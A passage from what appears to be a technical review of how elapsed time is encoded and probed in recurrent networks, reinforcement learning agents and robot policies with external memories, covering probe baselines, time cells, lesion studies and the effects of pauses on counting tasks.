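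A clock probe's target is position, which that study treats as a nuisance. Suppose the control values are a random reordering of the steps from 1 to 100. A linear regression on a single perfect counter would score about 0.01 on average, because the reordered values no longer rise with the count. On 100 time cells it would score 1.0, because it can assign each cell the value for its step. The selectivity would be near 1 for the counter and 0 for the time cells, though both states contain the exact time and the probe is equally simple for both.

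*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks in general because random labels do not guarantee that the representation lacks the information needed to predict them. This explains why its probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. Such a small gap is usually read as low selectivity, which contradicted other evidence in the paper. For elapsed time, a control score therefore partly measures how the state encodes time, showing whether the state gives each step its own direction or only moves along a shared one.

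Comparing two networks with the same probe avoids some of this ambiguity. The probe of Setzler and colleagues came within one step of the right answer far more often on one decoder than on the other, so the probe's flexibility alone cannot explain the high score. However, results in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) suggest that even a linear method can learn some of the task itself. The paper studies interventions that use a learned map from a network's state to the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. With nonlinear maps, they worked almost perfectly throughout the network's training. With linear maps, their success followed the network's own accuracy more closely but sometimes exceeded it.

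### Position stored by magnitude

Nonlinear probes can also fail to recover information that the network itself uses easily. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. With 30 possible symbols, the final state has to distinguish nearly 300 combinations of symbol and position.

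Large GRUs stored each position in its own group of directions. Small ones used the same directions for every position and marked the position by size. A simplified version of this code is

$$h = x_1 + \gamma x_2 + \gamma^2 x_3 + \dots, \qquad \gamma = 0.4,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector for the $j$-th symbol. The first symbol outweighs all the later ones together, so the network can recognise it, output it and subtract it. The second symbol then becomes the largest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the layers in order.

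They then tried to read the whole sequence from the final state with several probes:

| Probe | Accuracy, 64 units | Accuracy, 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| MLP | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Probe that peels off one symbol at a time | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Small size alone doesn't explain the failures. Csordás and colleagues also trained 64-unit GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, and so could not peel. The linear probe's accuracy on these networks was 0.89. Interventions gave results consistent with the probes. Swapping a position's supposed directions between two sequences never worked in the ordinary 64-unit networks, whereas replacing a symbol at the right magnitude produced the expected output 87% of the time.

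Csordás and colleagues trained their probes to predict which symbol was at each position. They did not fit a probe for the step count, and a linear one might have worked. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) nevertheless lists their result among the counterexamples to the claim that networks represent every feature as a direction, and names token position as the feature.

The small GRUs produce the shrinking sizes by gradually closing their update gates as the sequence goes on, so each symbol enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. For small gate values, the sigmoid is almost an exponential function of the gate's weighted sum of state and input, so for a gate to shrink by a constant factor at each step, this sum must fall by a nearly constant amount. If the gates shrink in this way and the current symbol has little effect on them, the weighted sum is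 a linear clock. A linear probe could then read the network's step count even if it could not read the stored symbols.

The scale itself would be a poorer target than its logarithm. Over nine steps, a linear fit of the step number to the values 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on has an R² of only 0.58, while the logarithm of those values decreases linearly with the step number.

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) studied an LSTM encoder and decoder, with 128 units each, trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words from their phonemes (the individual speech sounds). The first phoneme changed the encoder's state the most, and the change shrank with position, as in an onion representation. The direction of the change also rotated with position, so the same phoneme changed the state in similar directions at neighbouring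 positions but in nearly perpendicular ones at distant positions.

Momeni and colleagues then edited the encoder's final state to replace one phoneme and checked whether the decoder produced the intended sequence. When the edit turned a real word into an invented one, a formula with shrinking magnitudes and rotation succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% for Csordás and colleagues' formula. The difference came mostly from position 4 onwards, where the magnitudes are too close together to distinguish positions well. Exchanging a separate set of directions for each position never worked on these edits.

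The formula with rotation scores better even though it has fewer parameters. Adding rotation to the older formula slightly lowered its score. These results come from one trained network, and Momeni and colleagues expect that networks of other sizes may use other codes. As with the GRUs, the edits concern what the state stores at each position and do not test a readout of the step count.

### Predictions pulled towards the middle

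Even when a linear probe works reasonably well, its errors have a pattern that is easy to misread. It tends to predict steps that are too late near the start of an interval and too early near the end. Least squares produces this pattern automatically. On the fitting data, the covariance between the predicted and the true step equals the variance of the predictions, which is R² times the variance of the steps. The slope of the predictions against the true steps is therefore

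$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat t, t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)} = R^2 .$$

If a probe has an R² of 0.84 on 100-step episodes and its average prediction follows a straight line, it predicts, on average, about step 9 at step 1 and step 92 at step 100. With an R² of zero, it always predicts the middle of the episode. The slope of the line adds no information beyond R², and a ridge penalty flattens the line further.

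In *Distributed coding of duration in rodent prefrontal cortex during time reproduction*, Henke, Bunk and colleagues (2021) trained three gerbils to watch a black screen for 3 to 7.5 seconds and then walk for the same length of time. They used linear regression to decode elapsed time from random sets of 20 neurons, drawn from the 1,766 they had recorded. While the animals watched the screen, the decoded time was too late at the beginning and too early at the end. The same bias appeared when they shuffled the data, and it was even stronger with pure noise. This kind of bias is therefore not evidence that a brain or a network has a distorted sense of time.

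A second bias depends on the length of the interval. The gerbils walked too long after short intervals and not long enough after long ones. The time that Henke and colleagues decoded at the end of the walk showed the same bias more strongly, and barely differed between short and long intervals. They traced this to two types of ramping neuron. Neurons that ramp at a fixed rate indicate elapsed time accurately at every duration. Neurons that reach the same level at the end of every interval, and so ramp faster in short ones, track the fraction of the interval that has passed. A decoder fitted to all durations converts that fraction into seconds using the average duration of 5.25 seconds, so a 3-second interval and a 7.5-second interval both appear to end at 5.25 seconds.

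When Henke and colleagues mixed recorded neurons of the two types, the bias grew with the share of the second type. A probe for elapsed time in a recurrent network would make the same error on units that encode the fraction of the episode completed. Plotting the probe's predictions against elapsed time, separately for each episode length, would reveal the error because the lines for short and long episodes would have different slopes but end at about the same value.

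## Elapsed time in the state of reinforcement learning agents

In a reinforcement learning agent, unlike in a gerbil, researchers can record every unit, erase the state between steps, and run the same network with the weights it had before training. They have decoded elapsed time from the states of agents trained to time intervals and of agents whose task requires no timing.

### Agents trained to time an interval

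Deverett and colleagues looked for a timer in the agent that reproduces the interval between two flashes. They computed the first principal component of its LSTM's 128 cell-state values, which is the weighted sum of units that varies most. On average, this component rose steadily after the first flash, peaked at the second and fell back to its starting value over an equal interval. Longer intervals gave higher peaks. LSTMs trained on strings of the form $a^nb^n$ count up and down in much the same way, but this agent learned to do it from rewards alone.

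Principal component analysis does not use the step numbers, so the component is not a probe. A probe can detect a time signal that accounts for little of the state's variation, whereas here the timer accounts for more of it than any other direction. The plots show averages over many trials, so they do not show how accurately time can be decoded from the state on a single trial. The component also rises and then falls during each trial, taking each value twice. If the two halves are symmetrical, a linear probe for time since the first flash that used only this component would have an R² of zero over the whole trial.

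A second agent had no recurrent memory and chose each action from the current image alone. It still learned the task, though more slowly, and its waits varied more, were biased towards the middle of the range and generalised less well to new intervals. This agent kept time by moving its gaze. After the first flash, its gaze followed a fixed path across the screen until the second flash, then took another path to the target. The longer the interval, the further its gaze travelled along the first path. Because the image depends on where the agent is looking, it indicates how much time has passed. Activity in the agent's hidden layer also varied with the interval, although that layer carries nothing over from one frame to the next. A probe could therefore read elapsed time from an agent that has no internal clock.

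*A deep reinforcement learning agent trained for interval timing* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that times a repeating interval. The agent watches a video of 20 frames and has to mark every fourth one, earning 1 for a correct mark and losing 1 for a wrong or missed one. Most of the 256 units in its LSTM oscillated with one peak every four frames, and two principal components accounted for 86% of the variance. The units with the largest weights for the "mark" action oscillated most strongly and peaked on the frames that needed a mark. Because these weights are part of the agent rather than a probe, they are some evidence that the oscillation drives the action.

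The trained agent earned the maximum reward of 5 even on a blank video, and averaged between 4.59 and 4.99 on videos with moving images. Agents trained from the start on blank frames failed to learn the task. This suggests that changing images helped the agent learn to track time, but that it no longer needed them after training.

A probe for the frame number would detect little of this clock. If the state repeats exactly every four frames, each state occurs five times in the video, and no readout can predict the frame number with an R² above 0.04. The number of frames since the last mark is much easier to predict from the state. If the two main components move round a circle in four equal steps, a linear probe on them reaches an R² of 0.80.

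In both tasks, the reward depends directly on good timing. Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) weakened this dependence in *Chronocooked*. Their agent puts an onion in an oven, collects the soup once a hidden timer has run out, and is rewarded only for delivering it. Trying the oven too early carries no penalty, so an agent can succeed without any sense of time by trying constantly from the beginning. To detect timing, they recorded when the agent began the unbroken run of attempts that ended with the soup. A value of zero means that it tried constantly, while a value near the cooking time means that it waited. Recurrent agents with enough units performed the timing tasks and showed temporal control by this measure, whereas an agent without recurrence had limited success. This evidence is only behavioural, because the comparison did not probe the agents' state.

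### Counting laps with elapsed time held fixed

A probe for the number of events an agent has counted may actually be decoding elapsed time. Lu and colleagues designed a test to rule this out. Their state space agent, with 80 recurrent units, received one signal while "running", another for a single step at the end of each lap, and no input during pauses. It had to emit one pulse after each lap. Laps contained 10 to 60 running steps and up to two pauses of at most 25 steps each, all chosen at random, so elapsed time was a poor guide to the lap number.

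The agent counted laps with 100% accuracy over four laps. An agent that emits a pulse at every step can also end with the right count, so Lu and colleagues also scored the timing of the pulses. The agent scored 0.999 out of 1.

They then fitted a linear classifier to states from different episodes, all recorded at the same step, when some episodes were on their first lap and others on their fourth. The classifier identified the lap almost perfectly on the held-out half of the data. Elapsed time can't explain this, because it was the same in every sample. Each episode also contributed only one state, so no episode could appear in both the training and test halves.

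Other quantities still varied, since episodes that reached the fourth lap by that step must have had shorter laps or fewer pauses. A researcher could reverse this design to test for elapsed time, by selecting states with the same lap number and the same number of steps since the last lap signal and checking whether a probe can still predict the step.

### Time cells and ramping units

Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, compared a task that requires timing with one that does not. In the duration task, the agent receives two stimuli, each lasting 10 to 40 steps, with a 20-step delay between them, and must choose the longer one. In the memory task, it receives a "left" or "right" stimulus, waits through a 40-step blank delay, and must then choose the other stimulus. For each task, they trained 50 agents with 128 LSTM units to nearly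 100% accuracy, then froze the weights and recorded 5,000 episodes.

They classified units by criteria from neuroscience, based on each unit's average activity at each step of the interval. A ramping unit is one whose average activity follows a straight line closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 and a p-value of at most 0.05. A time cell is one with significant temporal information, defined as

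$$I = \sum_t p(t)\,\lambda(t)\,\log_2 \frac{\lambda(t)}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda(t)$ is the unit's average activity at step $t$, $\lambda$ is its average over the whole interval, and $p(t)$ is the share of samples at step $t$. For ramping units, Lin and colleagues subtracted the fitted line first, so that a ramp alone would not count as a time cell. Both kinds of unit also had to behave consistently across odd-numbered and even-numbered episodes, and a unit could meet both criteria.

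The time-cell criterion is broader than its name suggests, because nearly any change in activity that recurs across episodes meets it, including a brief response that fades after the stimulus. The information $I$ is zero if the average activity is flat and positive otherwise. To count as significant, it has to exceed the 99th percentile of 100 shuffled versions, in which Lin and colleagues shifted each episode's activity by a random number of steps before averaging. Averaging thousands of randomly shifted episodes produces an almost flat curve, so the threshold is close to zero.

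Before training, almost all units already qualified as time cells, which confirms that the criterion is easy to meet. None qualified as ramping units, and the results did not differ between the tasks. After training, both kinds appeared in both tasks, with more ramping units in the duration task. Time cells are therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned. Ramping units appeared only after training in these networks, but they don't show that the task requires timing, since they also appeared in the memory task.

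Lu and colleagues used nearly the same criteria for their state space agents and also counted the steps of a 30-step delay at which at least one unit's activity peaked. Agents whose units could only decay, without rotating, had peaks at an average of 2.5 of the 30 steps, yet they picked the longest of three stimuli about 87% of the time. The standard agents, which had a sequence of time cells, did hardly any better.

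### What the decoding scores show

Lin and colleagues decoded elapsed time with a linear regression in both tasks, including during the delay in the duration task, when the agent has nothing to time. The same group had found this in a larger agent with 512 LSTM units. In *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception* (Huang, Lin and Richards, 2022), a linear classifier identified the correct time step with 99.56% accuracy during the stimulus and 100% during the delay.

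The units also kept their timing when the stimulus length changed. A unit that peaked at step 12 of a long stimulus would peak at about step 12 of a shorter one, so the state tracked elapsed time rather than the fraction of the stimulus that had passed.

The accuracy of the regression is harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues split the recorded states by single time points, assigning 60% at random to the fitting set and 40% to the test set. For a 40-step delay, this puts about 24 states from each episode in the fitting set and 16 in the test set, so the probe can score well by using features specific to that episode.

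Splitting by episode would probably not have helped much, because the episodes are too similar. The state starts from zero, the input is blank during the delay, and the agent's actions do not affect that input. If the agent always responds to the stimulus equally fast, all 5,000 episodes of the memory task follow one of two paths, one for each stimulus. Two paths of 40 steps contain only 80 distinct states. A linear probe with 128 weights can match 80 states to any 80 numbers, as long as no state is a weighted sum of the others, even if the state changed over time with no regular pattern. The test set would then consist of exact copies of the states the probe had fitted.

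The trained networks may well have a smooth time code, as the ramping units in the duration task suggest, but a high decoding score adds little to this evidence. Adding noise to the state or varying the input during the delay would make the test more demanding. It would also help to assign each step a fixed random number, as in the control tasks for probes. If the probe predicts these numbers as well as the actual step numbers, its score reflects the small number of distinct states.

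### Value, policy and ramping

Lin and colleagues propose that agents need timing to learn the memory task, although the task itself does not require it. Their agents have one output that selects actions, called the policy, and another that estimates the value. The value rises during the delay as the reward gets closer. With their discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.68 when it is 40 steps away and 1 when it is due at the next step. This rise is almost linear, so a unit that tracked the value would easily meet the ramping criterion.

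To test this, they trained agents with separate LSTMs for the value and the policy. Many struggled to learn the memory task. In those that succeeded, the value pathway had many time cells and ramping units, whereas units in the policy pathway oscillated during the delay and almost none ramped. The value pathway also behaved nearly identically after "left" and "right" stimuli, while most units in the policy pathway responded in opposite ways. This division makes sense because the correct choice depends on which stimulus came first, but the expected reward doesn't.

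The result supports the proposal but has gaps. The agents that learned were a selected group, and the two pathways differed both in whether they estimated value and in whether they had to remember the stimulus. The paper's formula for the return also adds up past rewards instead of future ones, which is probably a slip in the notation. If the agents had learned from that formula, the value target would have been zero throughout the delay, and the ramps would need another explanation.

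Under this proposal, a probe that seems to decode elapsed time may be decoding the agent's forecast of reward. When the delay is fixed, each can be inferred from the other. Announcing a larger or smaller reward at the start of each episode would distinguish them, because this changes the forecast but not the elapsed time.

Tuning to location can also look like tuning to time. In another version of the memory task, the agent could walk around a triangular arena during the delay, and its units again met the criteria for time cells and ramping units. But when Lin and colleagues randomised stimulus, time and place separately, the units' information about these three variables fell significantly only when they randomised place. The units may therefore have been tuned to the agent's usual location at a given time rather than to time itself.

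### Removing time cells and ramping units

Lin and colleagues next removed units in two ways to test whether the agents depended on them. In the lesion experiments, they set the hidden and cell states of the chosen units to zero at every step, which also disturbed the remaining units through the recurrent connections. In the silencing experiments, they ran the LSTM normally and set the chosen units to zero only in the copy of its activity that went to the later layers. This left the recurrent dynamics intact, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the later layers not receiving those units' activity.

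The researchers removed 5 units, then 10, and so on up to 125 of the 128. For each agent, they repeated this with 50 random selections of time cells, 50 of ramping units and 50 from all units, and tested performance over 100 trials. In the lesion experiments, accuracy fell towards chance as more units were removed, and it fell equally fast for all three groups. Silencing also affected the three groups about equally, but accuracy dropped only after many more units were silenced. These results held for both tasks.

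Lin and colleagues conclude that time cells and ramping units contribute mainly by sustaining the recurrent dynamics, and that the later layers read from a highly distributed code. The difference between lesions and silencing supports this well. The equal effect of the three groups is weaker evidence, because the groups overlapped. In a network where a large share of the units are time cells, a random selection also consists largely of time cells. When there were no more time cells or ramping units to select, Lin and colleagues added other units, so the largest lesions removed nearly the same units in every group.

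In the duration task, a linear decoder fitted to correct trials predicted elapsed time equally well on incorrect ones, which suggests that the errors did not come from inaccurate timing. The agent must also remember the first duration through the delay and compare it with the second, and it can fail at either stage even if its timing is perfect. The result therefore shows that accurate timing is not enough for a correct answer, but not that the agent ignores elapsed time.

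### Why an untrained state reveals time

Untrained networks have time cells because researchers usually set the state to zero at the start of an episode, and zero is not a typical value once inputs arrive. The state then moves from zero towards its usual range, so its distance from zero indicates how many steps have passed.

In an LSTM with small random weights, the gates receive inputs close to zero and therefore have values near 0.5. The cell state is then a very leaky running total. If the candidate has an average value of $m$, the average cell state is

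$$c_t = m\,(1 - 0.5^t).$$

The cell covers half the distance to $m$ in the first step and 97% of it in five steps. After that the average hardly changes, so a linear probe can recover almost nothing about elapsed time from it unless the inputs change over the episode.

This matters more when episodes are short. If all episodes last 10 steps, a linear regression on this one noiseless cell predicts the step with an R² of 0.64, even though the cell has practically stopped changing halfway through. With 100-step episodes, the R² is 0.09. A real network has many units that settle at somewhat different speeds, which raises the R², and variable inputs, which lower it. A probe can therefore predict elapsed time well from an untrained network if the task has short episodes.

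Random recurrent weights can also be more useful than a probe at initialisation suggests. Deverett and colleagues trained an agent whose LSTM kept its random initial weights while the layers before and after it learned. This agent reproduced intervals as well as the one with a trained LSTM. The trained layers may have sent the LSTM inputs that made its state easier to use as a clock, or the agent may have kept time partly through its gaze, as the agent without memory did. The reported analyses of gaze and activity do not cover this agent.

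Lu and colleagues froze more of their network, fixing both the recurrent and input weights and training only the readout. Agents with HiPPO's initial values then identified the longest of three stimuli 50.4% of the time, compared with 88.1% after full training. Agents with random initial values and the same weights frozen were correct 34.1% of the time, which is about chance. An untrained state can thus contain useful information about time, but how much depends on its design, and training the input weights can make a large difference.

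### An apparent memory advantage

Reveron-Fonseca measured what training adds to an agent's time code and how useful that time information is to the agent. The experiment began as a test of memory on the XLand-MiniGrid task of picking up a red ball. Across 30 training runs, an agent with a 32-unit LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes on average, and a smaller agent without memory succeeded in 58.9%. The LSTM agent did better in 29 of the 30 pairs of runs and tied in the other.

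The gap could reflect memory of the scene, the LSTM's larger size, or its ability to count steps. To separate these, Reveron-Fonseca trained further agents, some of which received the current step divided by 32 as an extra input. The final test used 64 new maps:

| Agent | Told the step | Success on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 95.0% |
| Large network without memory | yes | 91.7% |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | yes | 91.5% |
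| Small network without memory | yes | 90.7% |
| Network that receives the last four views | yes | 74.2% |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | no | 67.0% |
| Large network without memory | no | 65.1% |
| Small network without memory | no | 61.9% |

Erasing the state lowers the LSTM's performance by 28 percentage points, and supplying the step as an input restores 24 of them. Reveron-Fonseca attributes only 9% of the 34-point gap between the small network and the LSTM to size, 78% to the step input and 13% to the LSTM's other effects. These shares apply when the small network is enlarged before it receives the step. If it receives the step first, the step accounts for 84%.

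The probe shows that the LSTM's state contains the missing information. Reveron-Fonseca compared its score with several baselines:

| Input to the probe | R², ordinary LSTM | R², LSTM erased at every step |
|---|---|---|
| State after training | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| State at initial weights | 0.52 | −0.07 |
| Current view | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| Trained state, shuffled step numbers | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Training raised the score in 19 of 20 runs. The baseline of 0.52 is high but not surprising, because episodes averaged only 9.5 steps and the drift away from zero covers much of that time. The increase to 0.84 means the unexplained share of the variance fell by two-thirds, from 0.48 to 0.16.

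The two scores are only fully comparable if both networks process the same episodes. An untrained agent rarely finds the ball, so its own episodes usually run to the 32-step limit, which changes the variance that R² is measured against. Reveron-Fonseca does not specify whether the untrained network was run on the trained agent's episodes or on its own.

Reveron-Fonseca concludes that the agent uses its recurrent state largely as a clock. The explanation is the one Pardo and colleagues gave for time limits: without the time, the agent's value estimates and learning signal are less accurate. The results fit this account, but they show only that the step can replace the recurrent state, not that the LSTM itself relies on the step. The LSTM might succeed by remembering where it has already looked, even if an agent with a clock succeeds in another way.

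An agent can use a clock to follow a schedule. Without memory or a clock, an agent that receives the same view twice has the same probabilities for its next action, and it can get stuck repeating itself. With a clock, it can turn around during the first few steps and walk forward later. Testing an agent that receives the step number only for its value estimate, and not for choosing actions, would help distinguish this explanation from the one based on learning.

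The network with the last four views received the step and more of the past than the large memoryless network, yet it did 17.5 points worse. An agent may not learn to use the information available to it within the training time, so any single comparison should be read with caution.

The audit also covers only one task, one learning algorithm and small networks, and its short episodes make elapsed time unusually easy to decode. Reveron-Fonseca planned in advance to compare the LSTM with the large network given the step. The agents that combine the step with an erased LSTM or a small network were exploratory, added after the main result and trained in only ten runs each. The paper is a preprint.

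### Baselines for a time probe

Together, these experiments suggest a set of baselines for any claim that an agent's state encodes elapsed time. Each addresses a different alternative explanation:

| Baseline | What a low score rules out |
|---|---|
| The same network at its initial weights | Drift that needs no training |
| The current observation | A visible cue, such as where the agent is looking |
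| The trained network with its state erased at every step | A cue in the current observation that appears only after the network's own processing |
| The last few observations together | A cue spread over several recent observations |
| Shuffled step numbers | A fit that scores well without any real relation to time |
| A fixed random number for each step | A score that comes from having too few distinct states |
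| The agent's location, value estimate or event count | A code for another quantity that changes with time |

In a comparison with the trained agent, the initial network should receive the observations recorded from that agent, so that both scores refer to the same steps. Each network also needs its own probe, because weights fitted to one set of states can fail on another that contains the same information. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* deals with this problem when it compares a drone agent's memory with and without an interruption. A probe fitted to uninterrupted flights may do worse after an interruption because the memory has lost information or because the states have moved, so the study also fits a separate probe to each condition.

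The erased LSTM in the XLand-MiniGrid audit was a separately trained agent, which succeeded less often and so played different episodes. Erasing the original agent's state while replaying its recorded observations would be a closer comparison. If a researcher shuffles the step numbers one by one to make a baseline, neighbouring states no longer have similar labels, so the baseline can't show whether a random split has let the probe learn individual episodes. Shifting all the labels in an episode by the same random amount, wrapping round at the end, keeps neighbouring labels similar, and a probe that still scores well above zero is recognising episodes.

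Quantities that change with time are the hardest to exclude, because the researcher has to think of them first. In the XLand-MiniGrid task, the late steps come only from episodes in which the agent has not yet found the ball. A state that records a long, unsuccessful search would therefore predict a late step, even if it does not count steps. Without the ball, every episode would last 32 steps and every search would fail, so the outcome of the search could no longer predict the step.

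## Elapsed time in external memories

The XLand-MiniGrid agent used its recurrent memory mostly as a clock, and that memory had to track time through its own updates. An external memory can make elapsed time readable before the policy has learned anything, because its write rule determines when each entry is added, where it goes and what label it gets.

### How stored observations reveal time

The most direct cue is a time stamp. If every stored frame is stamped with its step number, the newest stamp gives the step count. This works only if the stamps count from the start of the episode. SimpleMemVLA, a robot policy that remembers the last 120 frames at two per second, labels them with times that always run from 0.2 to 59.2 seconds, so the stamps do not give the elapsed time. During the first minute, however, copies of the first frame fill the empty places, and the number of real frames gives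 the time.

The size of a memory that adds one vector per step indicates elapsed time, but a linear probe may recover that time poorly from the output of attention, which is a weighted average of the vectors regardless of their number. Suppose only the first vector has a recognisable mark and all vectors get the same attention score. After $t$ steps, the mark has weight $1/t$ in the average. Over 100 steps, a linear regression that predicts $t$ from $1/t$ has an R² of only 0.23, although $1/t$ determines $t$ exactly. If the vectors also include position numbers, the newest one contains $t$ directly.

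A memory with a fixed number of slots soon fills up. After that, its size no longer indicates elapsed time, but its content still can. If the memory keeps its frames evenly spaced over the episode so far, the gap between them widens as the episode goes on, so in a scene that changes at a steady rate, neighbouring frames differ more and more.

Suppose a memory of 32 frames covers 320 steps of work, about one frame per 10 steps. If the robot also stands still for 100 steps, the frames have to cover 420 steps, so they are $420/31 \approx 13.5$ steps apart, and the pause takes up

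$$\frac{100}{13.5} \approx 7.4$$

slots, which in practice means 7 or 8 of the 32. The time stamps of all later frames are also 100 higher. Removing the stamps would still leave about a quarter of the memory showing a scene in which nothing happens.

### Pauses in a robot's memory

Zhang and An used two simulated counting tasks to test whether a robot policy relies on such cues. In the picking task, the robot puts a cube on a target one to five times, as instructed, and then presses a button. In the swinging task, it carries the cube back and forth between two targets up to three times before pressing the button. The camera image looks much the same before the second repetition as before the third, so the policy needs its memory of 32 time-stamped frames to stop after the right number of repetitions.

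They interrupted each episode twice, usually for 5 seconds (100 steps). The robot stood still, rolled its wrist back and forth, or closed its gripper on empty air and returned to its starting pose. In the "hidden" version of each test, the robot made the same movements, but the frames did not enter the memory and the time stamps did not advance.

| Interruption | Picking, in memory | Picking, hidden | Swinging, in memory | Swinging, hidden |
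|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 16 | 45 | 10 | 47 |
| Wrist movement | 16 | 46 | 10 | 45 |
| Grasp at empty air | – | – | 23 | 47 |

Without interruption, the policy succeeded in 47 of 50 episodes at picking and 44 of 50 at swinging. Pauses of half a second did little harm, but pauses of 1.5 seconds already cut the successes to 24 and 21. Two runs of the same condition can differ by 8 episodes, much less than these drops.

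With 5-second pauses, all 34 failures at picking and 36 of the 40 at swinging came from pressing the button too early. No episode that required two or more repetitions succeeded. All 16 picking episodes that required only one repetition succeeded, because the first opportunity to press the button was also the right one.

### Changing only the time stamps

To isolate the effect of the timestamps, Zhang and An multiplied them by a constant in episodes without pauses, without changing the frames. On the picking task, multiplying by 1.5 cut the successes from 47 to 18, and all 32 failures were early presses. When the timestamps were halved, the policy succeeded 24 times, and 23 of its 26 failures were extra repetitions or time-outs. Unfamiliar values cannot explain the result with halved timestamps, because those timestamps stay within the range seen in training.

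They also froze the stamps at the pattern of an episode of fixed length. One repetition at picking takes about 139 steps, so the 150-step pattern corresponds to 1.1 repetitions and the 600-step pattern to 4.3. In the 12 episodes that called for three repetitions, the policy always went on too long with the 150-step pattern and always stopped too early with the 600-step pattern.

Long pauses can show whether the policy follows the duration of an interruption or treats the interruptions as one extra repetition. Two 15-second pauses add 600 steps, more than four repetitions of picking take. A policy that follows the clock should press at its first opportunity, while one that adds a repetition should stop one repetition short. Zhang and An's original criterion gave a mixed result, and they realised that it could not separate the two explanations. They then fixed a new criterion, the number of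 repetitions before an early press, and tested it on new episodes with a model they had trained themselves. Where the task required three or more repetitions, all 29 early presses came after the first repetition.

Pauses lower success through the stored frames as well as the stamps. With 5-second pauses at picking, advancing the stamps without storing the frames left 17 successes, about as few as an ordinary pause. Storing the frames but freezing the stamps left 25, still far below 47.

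### A memory without time stamps

Zhang and An then trained two models from the same starting weights, one with time stamps and one without:

| Condition | Picking, stamps | Picking, no stamps | Swinging, stamps | Swinging, no stamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 41 | 42 | 48 | 47 |
| Two 5-second pauses | 17 | 21 | 10 | 14 |
| Same pauses, hidden | 38 | 44 | 38 | 46 |

Removing the stamps barely helped. In the model without stamps, replacing every pause frame with the last frame before the first pause did not help either. Filling the memory with repeated ordinary working frames, without any pause, did no significant harm, but blocks of identical frames did harm performance, even when the robot never paused. Two slots of identical frames did not reduce the successes, while twelve, about as many as two pauses take up, reduced them to 24 and 23. It is still unknown which property of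 these blocks the policy responds to.

Zhang and An fitted ridge probes to the memories of both models. They also inserted two 100-step pauses into the recorded demonstrations to see how much the probes' predictions would rise:

| Probe result | Picking, stamps | Picking, no stamps | Swinging, stamps | Swinging, no stamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R², elapsed steps | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.891 |
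| R², elapsed steps, without slot order | 0.999 | 0.782 | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| R², repetitions | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.955 | 0.920 |
| Rise in predicted steps | 199 | 113 | 197 | 55 |
| Rise in predicted repetitions | 1.38 | 0.94 | 1.31 | 0.53 |

For the second row, the probe received only the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the slots. It still did fairly well, which means much of the information about time does not depend on the order of the frames.

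With time stamps, the probe's count included almost every step of the pauses. At 139 steps per repetition, 200 steps equal 1.4 repetitions, close to the rise of 1.38 at picking. The probe for repetitions therefore appears to rely on the time stamps.

For the model without stamps, Zhang and An decided in advance that an R² of at least 0.8 would count as readable time, and both tasks met this criterion. They also decided in advance that pauses would count as inflating the reading if the predicted time rose by at least half of the 200-step pause and the predicted repetitions rose by more than 0.3. Picking met both conditions, but for swinging, the predicted time rose by only 27% of the pause, so they draw no conclusion from the pause test.

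They also caution that a probe for repetitions partly measures elapsed time, and vice versa, because the two rise together in the demonstrations. If the memory recorded only progress, the predicted time should not change during a pause, while a perfect clock should advance by 200 steps. The rises of 113 and 55 steps lie in between, but they are hard to interpret because the probe was never fitted to memories with long blocks of identical frames.

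The comparison also lacks an untrained baseline. The memory consists of camera images, and a probe might recover much of the same information from images passed through an untrained encoder.

### Other rules for filling a memory

If the filling rule is what makes pauses harmful, memories with different rules should respond differently. Zhang and An compared several policies at picking. The table gives successes without and then with two interruptions:

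| Memory | What it stores | Pause | Wrist movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly sampled frames | Frames at regular intervals | 47 → 16 | 47 → 16 |
| TokenDrop | Parts of the image that changed | 39 → 30 | 39 → 21 |
| Keyframes | Frames chosen by sub-goal | 38 → 39 | 38 → 38 |
| Text sub-goals | Descriptions of steps reached | 46 → 48 | 46 → 47 |
| SimpleMemVLA | Two frames per second | 50 → 47 | 50 → 38 |
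| LTM-π | One vector per step | 50 → 7 | 50 → 15 |

The pauses lasted 15 seconds for the first four memories and 5 seconds for the last two, so the losses are not strictly comparable, but the broad pattern fits the explanation. TokenDrop stores little while the robot stands still, but it does store the changing images when the wrist rolls. Neither interruption reduced performance for the two memories organised by sub-goal. However, the text memory failed nearly every swinging episode even without interruptions, so the lack of a loss there is not evidence of robustness.

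The last two policies fit the pattern less well. Zhang and An expected pauses to be almost harmless for LTM-π because it stores the change between consecutive frames. But its memory adds a vector at every step, even when nothing moves, and pauses caused mostly early presses. SimpleMemVLA also adds frames during a pause, yet it lost only 3 episodes at picking. At swinging, it lost 12 compared with hidden pauses.

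A pause can also lower performance just by taking up memory slots. In another task, the robot first watches a demonstration video, which shares the 32 slots with the frames of its own work. A 15-second pause cut successes from 33 to 7. Giving the video equally few slots without a pause left 4 successes, while reserving its usual slots during the pause brought the number back up to 32. Rescaling the time stamps made no difference. A drop in performance during pauses is therefore not enough to show that a policy reads elapsed time.

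### Training on pauses and removing them from memory

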